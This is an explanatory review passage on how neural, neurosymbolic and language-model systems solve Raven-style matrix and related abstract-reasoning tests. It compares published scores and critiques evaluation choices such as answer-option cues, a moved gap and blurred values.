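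Published scores also depend on the training data. Shi and colleagues report 85.7% on I-RAVEN for PrAE, an earlier system that estimates each cell's attributes and then uses explicit rules to predict the answer. Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Learning Abductive Reasoning using VSA Distributed Representations*, report 71.1% for the same system because they trained it on one arrangement and tested it on all seven. Their own system, ARLC, reached 92.4%, but it received the correct attribute labels instead of images.

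A stricter check is whether the new figure obeys the rules. *Diverse capability and scaling of diffusion and auto-regressive models* (Wang, Shang and Sompolinsky, 2024) represented each matrix as a grid of numbers with one rule, and counted an answer as right only if the same rule held in all three rows. This check accepts any valid answer and gives no credit for a nearly correct one. The best network, which used the design of the language model GPT-2 and was trained from scratch, completed 62.4% of the matrices correctly.

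Urgun and Arı (2025), in *An Analysis of Architectural Impact on LLM-based Abstract Visual Reasoning*, compared each answer with the single stored one instead. They gave four language models written descriptions of 1,200 RAVEN-FAIR matrices, without the answer options, and a program drew each model's answer. The best, GPT-4.1 Mini, got 46.9% when it answered once and 53.9% when it answered twice and tried again if the two answers differed too much. These scores are the best of five runs, so they overstate typical performance. However, the comparison could also lower scores by marking an answer wrong for a rotation of 45 degrees, although rotation never follows a rule in RAVEN. The models were already well behind the best available when the study appeared.

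### What to ask of a multiple-choice score

Chance is too low a baseline for a multiple-choice test. A more useful baseline is the score of a good solver that sees only the answer options, which is 94.2% on RAVEN. Without this comparison, even a very high score might be weak evidence of reasoning.

Some recent work uses the repaired set, including *I-RAVEN-X* (2025), a test for language models. But *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested ten recent models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 140 original RAVEN problems, with the matrix and all eight options in one image. The options could have given the answer away here too, but the models may not have used this cue, since the networks in the earlier experiments had learned it from thousands of problems with the answers marked. If they did use it, their image scores are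 too high. The study would then understate how much worse models do on images than on text, and any comparison with people would overstate how well the models do.

The text problems in the same study may have a similar flaw. Each cell is a string of characters, and the distractors are altered copies of the right answer, for example with two characters swapped or one added. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave the models the same problems without answer options and accepted any string that obeyed the rules.

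| Solver | With eight options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.0% | 38.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 69.0% | 55.5% |
| Nine people | 43.0% | 44.4% |

Claude and Grok, which answered without step-by-step reasoning, did much worse when they had to write the answer themselves instead of choosing from options. GPT-5, which reasoned step by step, did better. Across the models whose reasoning could be switched off, switching it off raised scores when options were given but had no consistent effect when they weren't. Haznitrama and colleagues suggest that the wrong options confuse a model during long reasoning. The same pattern would appear if the options contained a cue that a model could use without working out the rules. Giving models the options without the matrix could distinguish the two explanations.

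## Which designs carry a rule over to new cases?

The rule for the dots in the outline-and-dots problem is "one more each time". It doesn't depend on the size of the dots, so a person who finds it with small dots can use it with large ones. Most networks trained on matrices can't do this reliably, probably because they learn a rule together with the figures it came with. Some researchers have tried to separate the two by building networks that split each cell into elements and then pass on only how the elements relate. Others use a neural network to estimate the attributes in each picture and a separate part to reason about them with explicit rules.

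### Splitting each cell into elements

The Wild Relation Network turned each cell into a single vector, with no separate record of the outline and the dots. Mondal, Cohen and Webb (2024), in *Slot Abstractors*, describe a network that first divides each cell into *slots*. A slot is a vector meant to describe one element, and every cell gets the same fixed number of them. They fill up in these steps:

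1. An image network turns the cell into a grid of vectors, one for each small region.
2. The slots start with random values.
3. Each region's weight goes mostly to the slot that resembles it most, so the slots compete for regions.
4. Each slot changes to match the regions it has won. Steps 3 and 4 repeat a few times.
5. Another network redraws the cell from the slots, and training makes the drawing more like the original.

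The network learns only to redraw the picture from a few parts, so nobody has to label the elements. Redrawing tends to work best when each part is a separate object.

Next, the network compares the slots. It keeps one vector for what slot *i* looks like, *z*ᵢ, and another for where it is, *m*ᵢ. For every pair of slots it calculates

*r*ᵢⱼ = (*A z*ᵢ) · (*B z*ⱼ),

where *A* and *B* are learned and determine which kind of resemblance counts. The network turns these numbers into weights *w*ᵢⱼ that add up to 1 for each slot *i*, and the first layer then produces

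*s*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *C m*ⱼ,

where *C* is also learned. What an element looks like affects only the weights, and the vectors that go forward come from positions. If a star replaced every circle in the matrix, the weights could stay much the same. Mondal and colleagues call this a relational bottleneck. Several comparisons run side by side, so one can respond to shape and another to size, and later layers compare the relations with each other. The network scores each option by placing it in the gap.

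This is a loose form of correspondence finding. The weights show which elements go together, so the network never has to list whole matchings, whose number grows very quickly with the number of elements. A matrix from Procedurally Generated Matrices can contain 144 elements, which makes about 20,000 pairs. An earlier design also compared every pair with every other pair, and it ran out of memory on a processor with 80 gigabytes even when given one problem at a time. But when two pairings both look sensible, as in the two-shape matrix, splitting the cells into elements doesn't determine which pairing the rules follow, so the network has to learn that from the right answers.

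Mondal and colleagues checked which parts of the design mattered by removing them one at a time. They trained on problems made from five characters and tested on problems made from 95 others. On a task with a distribution of three values, the full network got 95.2% right. It got 89.1% without slots and 43.9% with an ordinary comparison that lets information about the characters' appearance through. On a task about matching relations, removing just the slots lowered the score from 91.6% to 49.9%.

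### Slots on the held-out tests

The table compares the Slot Abstractor with ten earlier networks in each regime of Procedurally Generated Matrices. PredRNet, from 2023, was the strongest of the ten overall.

| Regime | PredRNet | Best of the ten earlier networks | Slot Abstractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.4% | 98.2% | 91.5% |
| Interpolation | 70.5% | 78.5% | 91.6% |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 63.4% | 63.4% | 63.3% |
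| Held-out triple pairs | 67.8% | 67.8% | 78.3% |
| Held-out triples | 23.4% | 32.1% | 20.4% |
| Held-out line-type | 27.3% | 30.1% | 16.7% |
| Held-out shape-colour | 13.1% | 16.9% | 14.3% |
| Extrapolation | 19.7% | 29.0% | 39.3% |

The Slot Abstractor did best on problems where only the values were new. Its accuracy did not drop on interpolation, and it scored twice as high as PredRNet on extrapolation. Other networks have since scored higher on new combinations of familiar rules, but it still had the highest interpolation and extrapolation scores in the 2025 comparison by Małkiński and Mańdziuk.

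It did badly when a familiar rule applied to an attribute that had never had a rule in training, such as the colour of shapes. The relational bottleneck makes a rule less dependent on particular values, but the network still has to learn which attributes to compare.

Slots alone don't explain the extrapolation score. STSN, which has the best neutral score in the table, also uses slots but processes their contents with an ordinary transformer, and it scored only 20.4% on extrapolation.

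The comparison is also uneven because Mondal and colleagues trained the slot part beforehand on pictures from the neutral regime. That regime holds back no sizes or shades, so the slot part had processed large, dark shapes before the extrapolation test. Mondal and colleagues reasonably argue that people don't learn to see from scratch for each new task either. Barrett and colleagues had suggested that networks might fail on extrapolation because they couldn't perceive unfamiliar shapes, but this network got six problems in ten wrong even though the shapes were familiar to its slot part. Each score also comes from a single trained network, so small differences between networks mean little.

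### Estimating attributes, then testing rules

A more direct way to make a rule independent of particular figures is to write it without referring to them. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021) describe a system that does this, PrAE, in *Abstract Spatial-Temporal Reasoning via Probabilistic Abduction and Execution*. "Abduction" means reasoning from observations to the explanation that fits them best. A neural network estimates the attributes of each cell as probabilities, and the other part of the system holds a list of rules.

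Take the dots in the outline-and-dots problem. Suppose the network gives the right number of dots in each cell a probability of 0.9, and one dot too many a probability of 0.1. For each rule, PrAE goes through all the numbers the eight given cells might contain, keeps the sets that obey the rule, and adds up their probabilities:

score(rule) = Σ P(*n*₁) × P(*n*₂) × … × P(*n*₈).

It can do this row by row and multiply the results. In the first row, the progression fits if the cells have 1, 2 and 3 dots or if the network has misread all three as 2, 3 and 4, so the probability of a fit is 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 0.730.

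| Rule | First row | Second row | Two cells of the third row | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more dot each time | 0.730 | 0.730 | 0.820 | 0.437 |
| First two cells add up to the third | 0.747 | 0.081 | 1 | 0.061 |
| Same number in each cell | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0 |

Addition fits the first row slightly better than the progression does, because a few more misreadings are consistent with it, but the second row rules addition out almost completely.

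PrAE then applies the best rule to the third row. The two known cells there have 3 and 4 dots with a probability of 0.81, which would put 5 dots in the missing cell, or 4 and 5 dots with a probability of 0.01, which would put 6 there. When these probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the missing cell has 5 dots with a probability of about 99%. PrAE does the same for every other attribute, then compares its predicted probabilities with the ones the network estimates for each answer option. It picks the option with the smallest total difference.

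The rule doesn't depend on how the dots look or where they are, so it should work in a new layout. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained PrAE and several ordinary networks only on RAVEN's two-by-two grids and tested them on all seven arrangements. PrAE got 65.0% right on RAVEN and 77.0% on I-RAVEN, while the best ordinary networks got 53.0% and 29.1%. On RAVEN, PrAE beat the college students in two arrangements, one with two elements side by side and the other with one element above another.

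PrAE did much worse on three-by-three grids, where it got 28.6% on RAVEN. Its network recognised the size of single elements about 71% of the time in both two-by-two and three-by-three grids. But PrAE found the right rule for size in 90% of the two-by-two grids and only 65% of the larger ones, because small uncertainties about each element add up.

### Numbers that add when multiplied

Going through every possibility also becomes very slow. The elements in a three-by-three grid can form 511 different patterns, so a distribution of three values over these patterns has about 265 million versions. Hersche, Zeqiri and colleagues (2022), in *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*, avoid the list by doing arithmetic on vectors. Their system, NVSA, picks a random vector *e* for the number 1 and represents any number *v* as *e* multiplied by itself *v* times.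 Then

*e*ᵃ × *e*ᵇ = *e*ᵃ⁺ᵇ,

just as 2¹ × 2² = 2³. Multiplying the vectors for one dot and two dots gives the vector for three dots.

This special kind of multiplication produces a vector of the same length as the two it combines. Each vector can be pictured as a row of dials with positions numbered from 0 to 255. Multiplying two vectors means adding the positions of their matching dials, going back to 0 after 255.

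| Number | Dial 1 | Dial 2 | Dial 3 | Dial 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 203 | 88 | 140 |
| 2 | 34 | 150 | 176 | 24 |
| 3 | 51 | 97 | 8 | 164 |

The first two rows of this table add up to the third on every dial.

The method also works when the count is uncertain. NVSA represents a cell that probably has one dot and might have two as 0.9*e*¹ + 0.1*e*², and its neighbour as 0.9*e*² + 0.1*e*³. Their product is 0.81*e*³ + 0.18*e*⁴ + 0.01*e*⁵, so one multiplication covers every combination. To score the addition rule, it compares this product with the vector for the third cell and does the same in the second row.

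Shapes have no natural order, so NVSA represents them with unrelated random vectors. The order of multiplication doesn't matter, so circle × square × triangle in the first row of the outline-and-dots problem equals square × triangle × circle in the second. The matching products indicate a distribution of three values. Dividing the product by the third row's triangle and circle leaves the missing square.

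Hersche and colleagues gave PrAE and NVSA the correct attributes and timed them on 2,000 problems with three-by-three grids. A complete version of PrAE's search took 10.7 days and solved 97.5% of the problems. NVSA was 244 times faster, taking 63 minutes, and solved 96.9%.

NVSA scored 87.7% on RAVEN and 88.1% on I-RAVEN when it started from pictures. Most of its errors seem to come from perception, because it scored 98.5% and 99.0% when its training also included the correct attributes. It scored 68.3% on Procedurally Generated Matrices. Hersche and colleagues call this competitive with their retrained version of MRNet, an ordinary network, but MRNet's published score in the neutral regime is 93.4%. Written-out rules therefore didn't help much with pictures that were harder to read.

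### Who supplied the rules?

The main objection to PrAE and NVSA is that their designers did the hard part by building in the attributes and rules that generated the test problems. The RAVEN study's simple solver solved every problem when it had the same information, so a high score mostly measures how well the network reads the pictures. PrAE's transfer to new layouts is also less surprising because its rules already covered all seven layouts.

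The designers largely accept this. Zhang and colleagues write that an ideal method would find the hidden rules by itself. Hersche, di Stefano and colleagues say in *Probabilistic Abduction for Visual Abstract Reasoning via Learning Rules in Vector-symbolic Architectures* (2024) that the earlier NVSA needs complete knowledge of the problem.

One reply is that people don't start from nothing either, since they can count and compare sizes long before they take the test. In *Learning Algebraic Representation for Systematic Generalization in Abstract Reasoning*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2021) go further and argue that infants already have something like algebra, which lets them extend a pattern to new items. But knowing how to count is different from having a list of the rules behind a particular test, so the reply is more convincing if a system can start with something like counting and work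 out the rules from examples.

### Systems that learn their rules

Zhang, Xie and colleagues built such a system, called ALANS. It represents every value as a grid of numbers, starting from a grid for zero and multiplying by a fixed "next" grid for each step up. A rule is another grid, *T*, which the system works out afresh for each matrix. It looks for the *T* that comes closest to turning the first two cells of a row into the third:

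minimise Σ ‖*M*(first) *T* *M*(second) − *M*(third)‖² + λ‖*T*‖².

The last term keeps *T* from growing too large. Applying *T* to the third row gives the missing value. The designers don't have to define addition, but they still supply the attributes and the assumption that each one follows its own rule.

Hersche and colleagues took a different route in 2024 with Learn-VRF, which learns formulas from a set of training problems. In ordinary numbers, every formula has the form

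missing value = (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃) − (*c*₄ + *c*₅ + *c*₆),

where each *c* is the value in one of the given cells or zero. The system learns which cell goes in which place. A person might write the progression as "the second cell plus the difference between the second and the first", which gives 4 + (4 − 3) = 5 for the dots. Learn-VRF found another formula. It takes the last cell of the first row, subtracts the first cell of that row, and adds the first cell of the third row. For the dots this is 3 − 1 + 3, which is also 5.

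Researchers tested whether Learn-VRF's formulas carry over to new cases by removing one pairing of a rule and an attribute, such as progressions in size, from the training data and testing only on that pairing. Learn-VRF's accuracy was between 98.8% and 100% on all 11 pairings, while an ordinary network with 60 times as many weights got between 14.8% and 75.0%. Learn-VRF does well because all attributes use the same number code and share the same formulas, so a progression it learned from shades works for sizes too.

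The form of the equation also limits what the system can learn. Adding and subtracting cannot express logical rules about position, such as "an element appears in the third cell if it appears in either of the first two". Learn-VRF scored 99.1% with one element in the centre but only 50.9% on three-by-three grids.

A formula that checks only a row's total can also pick the wrong rule. Suppose the shades in a matrix are 9, 0, 9 in the first row, 6, 3, 9 in the second, and 3, 2 in the third, with the last missing. Addition fits both complete rows and gives 5. But both rows also total 18, so a formula that detects a distribution of three values by its total fits them too and gives 13. Camposampiero and colleagues used this example to explain why the formulas in their system, ARLC, have 12 places instead of six, which leaves room for extra checks. ARLC also learns one set of formulas for all three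 rows, while Learn-VRF learned a separate set for each. ARLC can also start from hand-written rules, which further training improved rather than erased.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Abductive Reasoning via Diverse Relation Representations in Vector-symbolic Architecture*, added a second kind of formula for the logical rules. Their system, Rel-SAR, treats each numerical rule as a weighted sum of the cells that must be the same in every row. For a progression that rises by 1, the second cell minus the first is always 1, and for addition, the third cell minus the first two is always 0. A small network picks the weights.

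| System | What the designer supplies besides the attributes | Input | I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrAE | every rule | pictures, trained on one layout | 77.0% |
| NVSA | every rule | pictures | 88.1% |
| ALANS | the form a rule can take | pictures | 78.5% |
| Learn-VRF | a formula with 6 places | correct attributes | 84.1% |
| ARLC | a formula with 12 places | correct attributes | 92.4% |
| Rel-SAR | a numerical and a logical formula | pictures | 98.0% |

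Rel-SAR scores about as well as the best ordinary networks. It also got 96.2% on RAVEN's three-by-three grids, compared with 57.1% for NVSA. But its training used labels naming the right rules, so it learned to recognise the rules more than to discover them.

On the test with missing pairings, Rel-SAR scored at least 97.9% when the attribute was shape or size but only 70.7% to 96.8% when it was colour. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because colour has ten possible values in I-RAVEN, more than shape or size. The network that picks the weights had learned the missing rule only from smaller numbers, so its lower scores on colour resemble the extrapolation failure of ordinary networks. Learn-VRF and ARLC, whose formulas are fixed after training, got at least 98.8% on colour.

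These results support part of the reply, because a system that starts with addition and subtraction can find several rules from examples without being given a list of finished ones. But the designers still decided that attributes are numbers and that rules have a certain form. The test with missing pairings is also easier than the one in Li's study, which removed a rule from training altogether. Learn-VRF had trained on progressions in other attributes, so its result shows that it can apply a known rule to a new attribute, but not that it can find a new kind of rule.

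### When the perception doesn't carry over

A rule that works for any attribute is of little use if the network can't recognise the attribute. Sun and colleagues tested recognition on cells with a single element, training the networks on some combinations of attributes and testing them on others. When shapes were in positions where they had never appeared in training, NVSA's network recognised none of the cells correctly and Rel-SAR's recognised 26.8%. For new combinations of size and colour, NVSA's recognised 29.3% and Rel-SAR's 82.6%.

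The number of elements in the training grids also affected how well the network handled new cases. After training on three-by-three grids with at most two elements, Rel-SAR's network correctly read every cell with three elements, but only 21.6% of those with six and none of those with eight. After training on up to three elements, it correctly read every cell with up to nine.

Learn-VRF and ARLC avoid this problem by starting from the correct attributes. In 2025, the group behind them published *I-RAVEN-X*, a harder test that challenges this assumption. Its rows have ten cells instead of three, and each attribute can have up to 1,000 values. It can also add irrelevant attributes and spread the probability of each value over its neighbours to imitate imperfect eyesight. *Towards Learning to Reason* (2024) had already extended ARLC to the longer rows and wider ranges. Because these matrices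 exist only in symbolic form, they test how a system handles uncertain values but not whether it can extract accurate values from a picture.

*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026), a review of systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules, describes similar results outside matrix problems. Some systems went from short additions to longer ones, or from the Tower of Hanoi with few discs to the puzzle with more. The review argues that such gains depend on whether the built-in knowledge is still valid in the new setting. In RAVEN and I-RAVEN it always is, because the same four types of rule generate the training and test problems. It may not be in Raven's own tests, where a few problems follow none of the usual rules.

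## Can language models solve matrices written as text?

Researchers write the matrix out as text for language models that can't take images as input. Here is the outline-and-dots problem as pairs of numbers. The first number in each pair stands for the outline (5 for a circle, 8 for a square, 6 for a triangle), and the second is the number of dots.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
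| Row 1 | 5 1 | 8 2 | 6 3 |
| Row 2 | 8 2 | 6 3 | 5 4 |
| Row 3 | 6 3 | 5 4 | ? |

The answer is 8 5. The rules are the same as in the drawing, but whoever wrote the numbers has already separated the outline from the dots, counted the dots and left out details that don't matter, such as where each dot sits. The outline always comes first and the dots second, so the solver only has to compare first numbers with first numbers and second with second. ANALOGY had to search for these correspondences, and FAIRAVEN sometimes got them wrong.

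The writer can influence how people match the parts. In the two-shape matrix, writing the top shape first in every cell favours matching by position, which is easier. Coding the outlines as 5, 6 and 8 can also mislead, because the numbers imply an order that the outlines don't have.

*On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) says this conversion arguably preserves the reasoning a matrix requires. That is fair for the rules, but Lovett and Forbus thought much of the difficulty lay in finding a good way to describe the figures, and the text already supplies a description. Text isn't necessarily easier for people, though. The nine people who tried the text matrices of Haznitrama and colleagues did much worse than the students had done on RAVEN's pictures.

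### Digit matrices

The best-known test of this kind comes from Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), who tested in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* whether GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, could solve matrices without any training on them. OpenAI had first trained GPT-3 to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of web pages, then trained it further to respond well to requests.

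Each cell of a *digit matrix* contains one or more digits in brackets. In the main experiment, a problem has up to three rules, and each rule governs one place in the cell. The rules are constant, progression (in steps of one or two) and distribution of three values. Other problems use a single logic rule, in which one row or column contains the digits that appear in either, both or exactly one of the other two.

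Forty students at the University of California, Los Angeles, first wrote their own answer to each problem and then chose from eight options. They had one worked example beforehand, while GPT-3 had no example or instructions. GPT-3 received the matrix as text that broke off after the opening bracket of the last cell, and the digits it wrote next were its answer. For the multiple-choice version, the researchers put each option in the gap and took the one that GPT-3 rated most probable. GPT-3 never received the options together, so it couldn't pick the most typical one as CoPINet could on RAVEN.

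GPT-3 did better than the average student on every type of problem, although the best student got everything right. Its odds of answering correctly were 1.88 times the students' when it wrote the answer and 6.27 times when it chose from a list. If the students had got 70% right, GPT-3 would have got about 81% right when writing answers and 94% when choosing them.

The same things made problems harder for GPT-3 and the students, but they affected GPT-3 far more. This table converts the odds into percentages for a solver who gets 80% of the easier kind right.

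| Easier kind | Harder kind | Students, harder kind | GPT-3, harder kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| two rules, no progression | two rules, at least one progression | 62% | 22% |
| three rules, fewer different types | three rules, one more different type | 71% | 50% |
| logic rule, digits lined up | logic rule, digits in shuffled places | 68% | 19% |

The last row shows the results when the text no longer indicated which digits corresponded. Suppose 7, 2 and 4 stand for a star, a cross and a ring, and a matrix row reads [7 2] [7 4] [2 4]. Every digit appears in two cells, but the 2 moves from second place to first, so comparing digits by place doesn't reveal the pattern. With the digits shuffled, the students lost some of their accuracy and GPT-3 lost most of its accuracy.

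Webb and colleagues also compared the students' results with those of 80 people who had taken Raven's Standard form in an earlier study. The error rates were similar, which they took as a sign that both tests draw on the same reasoning. But the two groups could have made errors for different reasons, since the students had no figures to take apart. Webb and colleagues also argued that GPT-3 couldn't have memorised the answers, because they had just invented the task. But a new problem can still resemble number patterns that are common on the web, so changing the problems while keeping the same rules is a stronger test.

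### Moving the gap

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, varied the digit matrices in two ways. In one version, the gap could be in any cell instead of always the last. In the other, symbols replaced the digits. About 300 people each solved ten problems of one version online. GPT-3 was no longer available, so Lewis and Mitchell tested its successors, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

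| Solver | Original | Gap moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

Replacing digits with symbols made little difference to the models' scores, so their success on these problems didn't depend on familiar digits. The symbol version left out progressions, because symbols have no order, and leaving out those harder problems may have raised the average enough to hide a small drop. Moving the gap lowered both models' scores by about 33 points, while people did slightly better.

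One likely reason is that a language model continues text, which gives the answer when the gap is in the last cell. When the gap is in the first row, the evidence for the rule comes after it, so continuing the text no longer gives the answer. GPT-4 understood the format, since it located the gap correctly in all nine positions of a simple matrix (GPT-3.5 managed six). But Lewis and Mitchell asked for only the answer, as briefly as possible, and didn't test models that work through a problem in writing first. They chose this because the original claim was about solving problems without such help.

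Webb, Holyoak and Lu had already replied to earlier criticism about a related task, which asks, for example, what "i j k l" becomes if "a b c d" becomes "a b c e". Most people answer "i j k m". Critics had scrambled the alphabet, printed the new order with each problem, and found that the models did much worse. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024), they argued that this was because using a scrambled alphabet requires converting letters into positions in a list, and language models count badly. A version of GPT-4 that wrote and ran code to look up the positions did about as well as people.

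Lewis and Mitchell disagreed, arguing that a person can see which letter follows *p* in a scrambled alphabet without knowing that *p* is the 21st letter. They also thought that turning letters into numbers defeated the purpose of the puzzles, which was to test ideas like "next" and "previous" without arithmetic.

The reply came out seven months before the results with the moved gap, so it doesn't address them, and difficulty with counting can't explain them. A broader form of the argument might explain them. Webb and colleagues hold that failing at a supporting skill doesn't show that a model can't reason, and filling a gap in the middle of a text could be such a skill. But if so, the 81% score on the original problems was also partly due to a convenient format.

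Nobody seems to have published a test of whether the fall persists in newer models when the gap is moved. The nearest evidence is about letter strings. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five newer models 1,200 problems each in one scrambled alphabet. Half the problems used neighbouring letters and half used letters two places apart.

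| Model | Neighbouring letters | Two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

In an earlier study, people scored 51.5% on the harder half. GPT-5.4 has therefore overcome the difficulty that the critics found in GPT-4, but GLM-5.3 hasn't. The drop in scores when the gap is moved may well have disappeared in the best models too, but results on letter strings can't show whether it has.

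### Which rules GPT-4 could work out

Unlike digit matrices, I-RAVEN has a rule that requires adding numbers. The ARLC researchers, whose system represents numbers as vectors and applies formulas to them, tested GPT-4 and Meta's open model Llama-3 70B on 500 I-RAVEN problems with one element per cell. *Towards Learning to Reason* reports how the scores changed as the models received more help.

| What the model received | GPT-4 | Llama-3 70B |
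|---|---|---|
| all attributes together, with the options | 56.0% | 22.8% |
| all attributes together, without options | 74.8% | 79.0% |
| one attribute at a time, without options | 91.4% | 83.2% |
| the same, taking the most common of seven answers | 93.2% | 84.8% |

When the model was not shown the answer options, it wrote the missing values, and a program then picked the option that matched most of them. Asking about one attribute at a time left the model even less to do, because it removed part of the goal management that makes problems with several rules hard for people.

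Even with this help, GPT-4 had trouble with sums and differences. It found the right value for every constant and progression and for 99.5% of distributions of three values, but for only 73.6% of arithmetic rules. With all the attributes together, it found the right value for 27.1% of arithmetic rules. In one problem GPT-4 got wrong, the shades were 8, 2, 6 in the first row and 1, 0, 1 in the second, and the third row began 8, 7. Subtracting the second shade from the first gives 1, but someone who looked only at the third row might see a countdown and answer 6. About half of GPT-4's mistakes (32 of 68) similarly fit a rule that works for only part of the matrix.

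### Rows of ten cells

These problems were public and used small numbers, so the same group wrote *I-RAVEN-X*, which has rows of ten cells, ranges of up to 1,000 values, up to ten irrelevant attributes per cell, and uncertain values. In an addition problem, the last cell of a row is the sum of the other nine. When the values are uncertain, a cell might have a 60% chance of five dots, 25% of four and 15% of six.

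The group tested GPT-4 and Llama-3 again, along with three *reasoning models*, which write out long working before they answer: OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, and a smaller model that had learned from R1's output. All were current in early 2025 and are now far behind the best models. The group gave each reasoning model all the attributes and the eight options in one prompt, but still gave GPT-4 and Llama-3 one attribute at a time and seven attempts. ARLC solved the same kind of problem, first with hand-written rules and then with rules it had learned from examples with up to 50 values.

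| Solver | Three cells, up to 10 values | Ten cells, 100 values | Ten cells, 1,000 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 85.0% | 73.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4 | 93.2% | 79.6% | 76.6% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 86.6% | 77.6% | 81.0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 92.6% | 82.4% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.6% | 84.0% | 82.8% |
| DeepSeek R1, smaller version | 78.4% | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| ARLC, rules learned | 98.4% | 95.0% | 90.6% |
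| ARLC, rules written by hand | 97.2% | 100.0% | 99.7% |

The models' scores on the longer rows look better than they are. In I-RAVEN-X, shape never follows an arithmetic rule, and size and shade each follow one a quarter of the time. Each attribute has only two values among the eight options, so a solver who can't work out an attribute still has an even chance of guessing it. Someone who never solved an arithmetic rule but made no other mistake would get size right seven times in eight, and shade too, for a score of

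7/8 × 7/8 = 76.6%.

GPT-4 scored exactly that with 1,000 values. On arithmetic alone, it wrote the right value 8.4% of the time, and Llama-3 0.4%.

The reasoning models' reported arithmetic scores are much higher, at 60.8% for o3-mini at medium effort and 65.8% for R1. *I-RAVEN-X* presents this gap as evidence that reasoning models generalize far better. But GPT-4 and Llama-3 had to write the value themselves, while the reasoning models chose from options and could guess correctly half the time. If GPT-4 had guessed whenever it didn't know, it would have got about 54% right, and Llama-3 about 50%. The reasoning models' real advantage in arithmetic was therefore probably between 7 and 16 points, rather than more than 50 points. Their overall scores fit this reading. A solver with o3-mini's 60.8% on arithmetic and no other mistakes would score 81.4%, and o3-mini scored 81.0%.

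The reasoning models clearly needed less help than GPT-4. They kept track of all three attributes in a single prompt, whereas GPT-4's arithmetic score on these problems fell to 1.1% when it received all the attributes together.

ARLC outperformed all the models, and its learned version generated 61.6% of the arithmetic values correctly without answer options. The learned version is the more interesting comparison because it was trained only on smaller numbers, while the hand-written version started with exactly these rules.

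### Irrelevant and blurred values

With ten irrelevant attributes, the 29 given cells contain 377 values, of which only 87 matter. The group tested o3-mini (at medium effort) and R1 on ten-cell rows with 1,000 values.

| Condition | o3-mini | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| exact values, nothing irrelevant | 81.0% | 82.8% |
| 1 irrelevant attribute | 76.0% | 78.2% |
| 5 irrelevant attributes | 71.2% | 78.6% |
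| 10 irrelevant attributes | 69.8% | 77.0% |
| blurred, true value at least 70% likely | 75.0% | 67.4% |
| blurred, true value at least 51% likely | 75.6% | 63.0% |
| 10 irrelevant attributes and the stronger blur | 17.0% | 23.2% |
| Chance level | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Irrelevant attributes hurt o3-mini more, and blur hurt R1 more. Neither problem alone brought the two models close to guessing, but both together did. This is surprising because the true value is always the most likely of the three, so a solver could ignore the other two and be left with an ordinary problem with some irrelevant numbers.

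The group suggests that the prompts may have become too complicated for the models to find the pattern, or that the models may be unable to keep track of many uncertain values at once. o3-mini may also have sometimes reached its limit of 25,000 tokens (pieces of text), since it wrote about 18,500 per problem in the hardest condition. The group scored a problem without an answer as if the model had chosen the first option. The token limit can't explain R1's collapse, since R1 wrote only about 7,100 tokens on average. Neither model had an outside tool for filtering the numbers. The group tested no people, so nobody knows how far human scores would fall.

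### What ARC-AGI scores imply for matrices

The newest models have no scores on digit matrices or I-RAVEN-X, but they do have scores on ARC-AGI, another test of finding rules from a few examples. François Chollet introduced it in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver must work out the change and apply it to a new grid, with no answer options to choose from. In the usual text version, a digit from 0 to 9 stands for the colour of each square.

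The best program in the test's 2024 competition got about 54% right. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 scored 98.5% on version 1 and 95.0% on the harder version 2 in September 2026. By mid-November, GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8% on version 2, and the best models from Anthropic and Google were within two points of that.

This is good evidence that such models could solve ordinary matrices written as text. ARC-AGI leaves more for the solver to work out than digit matrices do. The text lists each square's colour but not which squares form an object, so the solver has to find the elements, decide which ones correspond and choose which attributes matter. The changes also vary far more than the handful of rules in a matrix test. A model that can do this should have little trouble with the outline-and-dots problem written as number pairs, or with a gap in the first row.

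Progress on ARC-AGI is weaker evidence about the harder versions of I-RAVEN-X, because ARC-AGI's colours are exact and its tasks don't require adding nine large numbers. Developers also know the test well and routinely report scores on it for new models, so some of the progress may come from training on similar tasks.

A high score also doesn't show that a model found the rule a person would find. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, tested this on ConceptARC, a simpler set of 480 tasks about ideas such as "inside and outside", by asking for the rule in words as well as the new grid. OpenAI's o3 got 77.1% of the grids right from text, and people got 73.0% right from pictures. But the models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did.

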